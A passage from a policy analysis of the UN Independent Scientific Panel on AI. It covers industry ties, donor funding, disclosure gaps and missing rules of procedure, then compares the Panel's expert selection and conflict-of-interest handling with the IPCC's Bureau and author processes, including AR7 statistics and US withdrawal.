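The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have kept company employees off the main committee but, as a compromise, allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. This would have kept much of the expertise while leaving the main report to people without such ties.

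Excluding company employees would not have made the Panel independent of industry, though. Oweke notes that companies fund much AI research, which gives academics an incentive to favour commercial applications over work on AI's effects on society. He also doubts that the Panel can protect its members from their employers' influence, since some large firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff.

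The Panel's first report shows where such interests could matter. The members cite two sources about GigaChat, Sberbank's language model. One is a trade magazine's article on the diagnostic accuracy of a health assistant that uses the model, and the other is a company post about a newer version. Their first example of AI's scientific benefits in the executive summary is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had also relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired.

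These references do not show that anyone acted improperly. AlphaFold is an obvious example, the *International AI Safety Report* is a major review of the field, and the reference list also includes language models from many other companies and countries. But readers cannot tell who proposed a source or whether someone without a stake checked it. A recusal rule would deal with this with little disruption, because well over 30 members would still be free to decide on any one product.

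The Panel's procedure for approving its report limits what a single member can do. According to Bengio, each member could review the full text at the end and refuse to sign off, in which case the report would have recorded the disagreement. No member refused. An objector could not have blocked the report, whether out of scientific doubt or loyalty to an employer. Members could still influence the wording earlier because the Panel sought consensus, and Ressa described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

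### Donors and the secretariat

The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", so the Panel depends on voluntary contributions for much of its work. In the July report, the Panel's secretariat thanks four donors and writes that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings.

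In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), published a week after the report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised how little the report disclosed. They pointed out that it named the donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and did not separate money from help in kind. It also contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They said this was "not evidence of capture", but argued that the public should not have to take the Panel's independence on trust.

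All three donor governments have nationals on the Panel, and Spain also co-facilitated the resolution and offered to host the first meeting in person. But 34 other countries have nationals on the Panel too, and the Assembly appointed the members before the Panel had done any work for donors to influence. The risk of donor influence is greater in future years, if a government can choose to pay for one thematic brief and not another. Tucker and colleagues propose pooled funds to prevent this, along with published declarations and a standing committee on conflicts of interest that could apply recusal rules. Their article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

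They also wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's findings. The resolution, however, gives governments no right to approve its reports, and according to the UN's FAQ, the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". UN staff were still closely involved in producing the report. Nine officials from bodies including UNESCO, the ITU and the UN human rights office served as rapporteurs, and three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. The secretariat had those three report to the Panel on content to protect the Panel's independence. It did not describe a similar arrangement for the rapporteurs.

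In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made a more serious allegation, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose technology the Panel assesses. According to the British news outlet's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". Under the resolution, a conflict is an interest that *may* affect someone's impartiality, so acknowledging one would not mean admitting that donors had changed the findings.

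### Rules of procedure

Governments left the Panel to write its own rules. On the day of the appointment, the UK asked for these to be published, but the Panel does not appear to have published any. In June the UK asked again whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and how members and non-members had divided the drafting. Most public information about the Panel's working methods comes from the co-chairs' answers to the Assembly and a few pages at the end of the July report. A written procedure would be more useful, because members could refer to it in a dispute and outsiders could check whether they had followed it.

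The resolution does not say how to fill a vacancy, so if a member resigns or dies, it is unclear whether the seat stays empty or the Secretary-General recommends a replacement to the Assembly. There is also no procedure for removing a member. The Panel may not have the power to settle these matters itself. The UN's regulations for experts on mission cover conduct and accountability and may offer a way to deal with serious misconduct, but a new conflict of interest need not involve misconduct.

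AI researchers often change jobs, so a Panel member could easily move to a new employer before 2029. If a professor on the Panel joined Google DeepMind, for example, they would have to disclose the new job, but the resolution would not require them to leave the Panel. Even a third member at the same company might not break the affiliation limit, because the limit applies to "selected candidates" and not explicitly to people already serving.

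The resolution also leaves open whether members can serve a second term. All 40 terms end on the same day, so without reappointments the whole Panel would be replaced at once, and no experienced members would remain to explain how it had worked.

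## How the IPCC chooses its experts, compared

The IPCC's members are governments, so a simple comparison with the UN Panel is misleading. The 195 member governments elect a Bureau of 34 scientists to lead the work, and the Bureau selects several hundred authors for each major assessment. The UN Panel's 40 members both run the Panel and write its report.

Governments elect the IPCC's leaders one by one but never vote on its authors. For the AI panel, governments in the UN General Assembly voted on the authors as a single list and left the members to choose the co-chairs. Although only the IPCC has "intergovernmental" in its name, the General Assembly has a more direct formal say over who writes the report than the IPCC's governments do.

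### Electing the Bureau

The IPCC (2023) sets out its election rules in Appendix C to the Principles Governing IPCC Work. Only governments can nominate candidates. The secretariat invites nominations at least six months before the election and puts each nominee's CV online, though governments can also propose someone at the meeting. Each government has one vote, normally cast by secret ballot, and a candidate needs a simple majority to win. If nobody gets a majority, the two leading candidates go to a second ballot.

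Each of six regions has a fixed number of seats. Europe has eight, Africa seven and Asia six. South America, the South-West Pacific, and the region that combines North America, Central America and the Caribbean have four each. The chair does not count towards any region's seats. Once a region has filled its seats, its remaining candidates drop out of later ballots.

The IPCC's quotas give African countries only 21% of the regional seats, although they make up 28% of its members. Their share of the UN Panel is almost the same, at 20%. The main benefit of a quota is certainty, because every region knows its number of seats before nominations begin, and no region can exceed it.

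One co-chair of each working group must come from a developing country, much like the rule for the UN Panel's co-chairs. But at least one must also come from a country ready to host the group's technical support unit, whose staff help the authors. That condition probably favours rich countries.

Bureau members serve for one assessment cycle, and the rules limit how often they can hold the same office. If a member resigns, their region nominates a replacement. If the chair leaves, the IPCC holds a new election. The resolution on the UN Panel does not cover reappointments or vacancies.

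### Choosing the authors

Under Appendix A to the same principles (IPCC, 2018), governments, Bureau members and observer organisations can propose authors. Observer organisations include universities and non-governmental organisations that the IPCC has admitted to its meetings. The Bureau of each working group then selects the authors, and can add experts it knows from their publications.

The government route runs through a national focal point, often a ministry or a weather service. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports that scientists put themselves forward or are put forward by a colleague, and the focal point sends only some of the names to the IPCC. A scientist can therefore be rejected before the Bureau sees an application. The UN's open call did not include this national screening step.

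In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) presents the IPCC's selection process as a model for AI research. He describes a broad call for nominations, followed by selection based on expertise and several kinds of diversity, and finds "strong assurances for both inclusion and expertise". This is generous on inclusion, because the focal points filter nominations and some countries submit none.

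The Bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and expertise, geographical representation, gender balance, and a mix of newcomers and people with IPCC experience. An author team should have at least one member from a developing country and normally two or more. As in the UN resolution, these aims have no order of priority.

The IPCC's "range of views" criterion is a useful addition. The UN's criteria call for an interdisciplinary perspective, but a computer scientist and a lawyer can hold the same views on AI. AI researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is, and the UN's reviewers had no explicit duty to include people from different sides of that debate.

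The IPCC also tells its member governments more about how it chose its experts. Every member government can see the secretariat's lists of proposed experts and check whom the Bureau passed over. The Bureau must also report on the selection and on how far it met its aims. The General Assembly saw only the names of the 40 successful candidates for the AI panel.

### The Seventh Assessment Report

The most recent large selection was for the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7), a set of three working group reports and a synthesis. The IPCC (2025) announced the authors on 18 August 2025, eight days before the General Assembly created the UN Panel. The selection also included review editors, who check how authors deal with reviewers' comments.

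| | Sixth Assessment Report | Seventh Assessment Report |
|---|---|---|
| Nominees | About 2,827 | 3,771 |
| Authors and review editors | 721 | 664 |
| Countries | More than 90 | 111 |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |

The number of nominees for the sixth report comes from an IPCC factsheet (2024), which lists 743 selected experts rather than 721. These totals change as people resign or join.

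About one in six nominees became an AR7 author, while one in 65 applicants joined the UN Panel. The IPCC's focal points had already removed an unknown number of people before nomination, so these rates don't show that the IPCC is less selective.

The developing countries' share rose mostly because there were fewer experts from developed countries. The percentages imply about 317 experts from developing and transition countries in the sixth report and about 339 in the seventh, an increase of about 22, while the number from developed countries fell by about 80.

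### Where the authors work, and who shapes the text

Tandon, writing for the climate news site Carbon Brief, found that half of the AR7 authors are citizens of Global South countries, but only 42% work at institutions there. The UN Panel has the same difference between nationality and workplace. The 42% is still a record for an IPCC assessment. IPCC scientists had told Carbon Brief that researchers from the Global South often find it easier to apply through an institution in the North.

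The UN Panel has the same share by nationality, but at most 35% of its members work mainly in the Global South. The gap is about three people on a panel of 40, and Carbon Brief's definition of the Global South is slightly wider. The UN's selection was no better than the IPCC's on this measure, even though its applicants did not have to go through a focal point.

The IPCC has no limit by nationality. The United Kingdom has the most authors working in it, 59, followed by the United States with 55. The UN's limit of two members in 40 would equal about 33 authors in a group of 664, so both countries are well over it by workplace. But 28 of the 59 authors working in the UK are citizens of other countries and only 31 are British, so a nationality limit would have done little about the concentration of authors in British institutions.

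It is much harder to tell whether formal regional balance has changed who shapes the reports. The regional mix of authors does not closely match the Bureau's quotas. Africa has 21% of the regional seats on the Bureau, but only about 70 authors, or 11%, work there. Europe has 24% of the seats and more than 30% of the authors.

Regions with equal numbers of authors could still have unequal influence. The IPCC's total combines coordinating lead authors, who are responsible for whole chapters, with lead authors and review editors, so a region could have a large share of the total but few people in charge of chapters. Lead authors may also recruit contributing authors, whom the balance requirements do not cover. The share of Global South authors is highest in the working group on impacts and adaptation and lowest in the one on physical science.

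Adam Standring, who has studied diversity among IPCC participants, presents capacity building as an important alternative to the existing approaches. He means developing the expertise and experience of both individuals and the organisation. This fits the evidence from AR7, since a seat is more useful to someone with time, staff and access to research. But building capacity would take far longer than changing a quota, and the UN Panel's members serve for only three years.

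### Who reviews conflicts of interest

The two bodies differ most clearly on conflicts of interest. The UN resolution assigns nobody to review members' disclosures, while the IPCC (2024) has a detailed policy, which governments first approved in 2011.

A conflict-of-interest committee reviews every nominee for the Bureau before the election. The committee consists of the IPCC's elected senior leaders and two legal experts from its parent organisations, the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization. A nominee is ineligible if the committee cannot resolve their conflict. The Bureau of the relevant working group reviews authors for conflicts before they start work. Everyone must update their disclosures annually.

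The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias. A person has a conflict if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. A strong opinion counts as bias, which the Bureau should handle by choosing people who hold different views. Someone with a conflict can resolve it by, for example, selling shares or withdrawing from the relevant discussions. In exceptional cases, an author with an unresolved conflict can stay because their contribution is unique, but the committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for letting them stay.

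This is close to the standing committee that Tucker and colleagues proposed for the UN Panel, but it has weaknesses. The disclosure forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. The reviewers are also mostly insiders. Committee members cannot judge their own cases, but they can judge those of close colleagues, and each working group's Bureau reviews authors it wants to appoint.

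The IPCC's conflict-of-interest committee reported to governments in March 2026 that it had reviewed 46 disclosures from members of the Bureau and of a related body on greenhouse gas inventories, and had found no conflicts (IPCC, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether this result reflects careful recruitment or lenient review.

The policy does not exclude company employees, either. Tandon found an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco among the AR7 authors, all of whom had gone through the conflict review. If the UN adopted the same policy, employees of Google DeepMind or Sberbank could probably remain on the Panel, but someone would have to decide when they should withdraw from a discussion.

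### The two procedures side by side

| | UN Panel | IPCC Bureau | IPCC authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Individuals apply; governments may put names forward | Governments only | Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members |
| Who selects | Secretary-General, after a review by three UN bodies | Governments | Bureau of each working group |
| Final decision | General Assembly, in one vote on the whole list | Governments, in a ballot for each post | Bureau of each working group |
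| Size | 40 | 34 | 664 for AR7 |
| Regional rule | "Balanced geographic representation" without quotas | Fixed seats for six regions | Balance as an aim; at least one author per team from a developing country |
| Limit per nationality | Two | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Disclosure | At nomination and during the term; no named reviewer | Before election and annually; conflict committee reviews | Before work starts and annually; working group's Bureau reviews |
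| Term | Three years | One assessment cycle, usually five to seven years | One report |
| Governments' role in approving the text | None | Approve summaries line by line and accept full reports | Same as for the Bureau |

### What governments gain and what it costs

Under Appendix A, IPCC governments agree on the wording of each Summary for Policymakers line by line. They accept the much longer chapters as a whole. The approval session for the final synthesis report takes five to seven working days.

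In the United Nations University policy brief *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue that this approval secures political support from all 195 governments. They note that IPCC assessments formed the scientific basis of the Paris Agreement. A government that has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. But they also write that approval slows the work, brings political negotiation into a scientific text and may soften some findings.

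Governments approve the summary, but it must be consistent with the chapters, and the IPCC consults the coordinating lead authors to ensure this. However, authors may also edit an accepted chapter to match the approved summary.

No government could weaken the UN Panel's first report in a final negotiation, but none is committed to it either. A government that dislikes a finding can truthfully say it never agreed to the text. The rejected Plenary on AI would have moved the Panel closer to the IPCC's arrangement.

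Governments' control over the timetable may be a bigger drawback than line-by-line approval. In October 2026, IPCC governments failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the AR7 reports, more than a year after the Bureau had chosen the authors. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes two broad camps. One wants all three working group reports in time for the UN's 2028 review of climate action. The other, whose most vocal members include India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wants at least one of them to come later.

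A serious argument for going slower is that meeting the 2028 deadline would leave authors less than three years, as Bomzan (2026) points out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network. But a dispute about the schedule has also delayed the budget. Governments agreed a budget for 2027 only at a resumed session in early December, and they again put off deciding the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

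The UN Panel published its first report within five months of its members' appointment, faster than the IPCC produces its reports, but choosing experts accounts for little of the difference. IPCC governments agreed the outlines of the AR7 reports in February 2025, and the Bureau announced the authors about six months later. The UN took four and a half months from the open call to the appointment. The IPCC spends most of its time electing the Bureau, agreeing what to write, and writing and reviewing several very long reports.

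The UN's procedure is simpler than the IPCC's, but it concentrates the choice in the Secretary-General's office. An IPCC government that objects to one candidate for the Bureau can vote for another by secret ballot without affecting the other posts. Ukraine had no such option when it objected to Neznamov. But IPCC governments cannot vote down an individual author, so the IPCC's rules would have helped Ukraine only if Neznamov had been standing for the Bureau.

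### When a government withdraws

The IPCC depends on its member governments, and the United States has pulled back from it since 2025. In February 2025 it did not attend the meeting in China where governments agreed the AR7 outlines. NASA also ended funding for a technical support unit, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025). On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered government agencies to withdraw from the IPCC as soon as possible, in a memorandum reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

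The State Department had cancelled its usual nomination process by then. Ten US universities and colleges with observer status formed an alliance in March 2025 and nominated more than 280 authors in April, according to *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, a page by the American Geophysical Union, which hosts the alliance. The alliance has also raised money for travel that the government used to support.

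Nominations from universities prevented a collapse in the number of US authors. Tandon counts 55 AR7 authors who work in the US, down from 74 in the previous assessment. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* gives a lower figure for AR7, 46, but 210 for the fifth assessment, so the decline began well before 2025. Pamela McElwee, who helped coordinate the universities' nominations, said the lack of federal support was not the only cause of the decline and that having fewer Americans had "made space for other folks".

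Federal scientists were harder to replace. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, whom the IPCC lists as having retired in April 2025. Katherine Calvin kept her elected post as co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions after NASA dismissed her as its chief scientist.

American researchers could be nominated without their government because several US universities already had observer status. In a country without such institutions, a scientist whose focal point refused to nominate anyone would need a foreign organisation or a Bureau member to nominate them.
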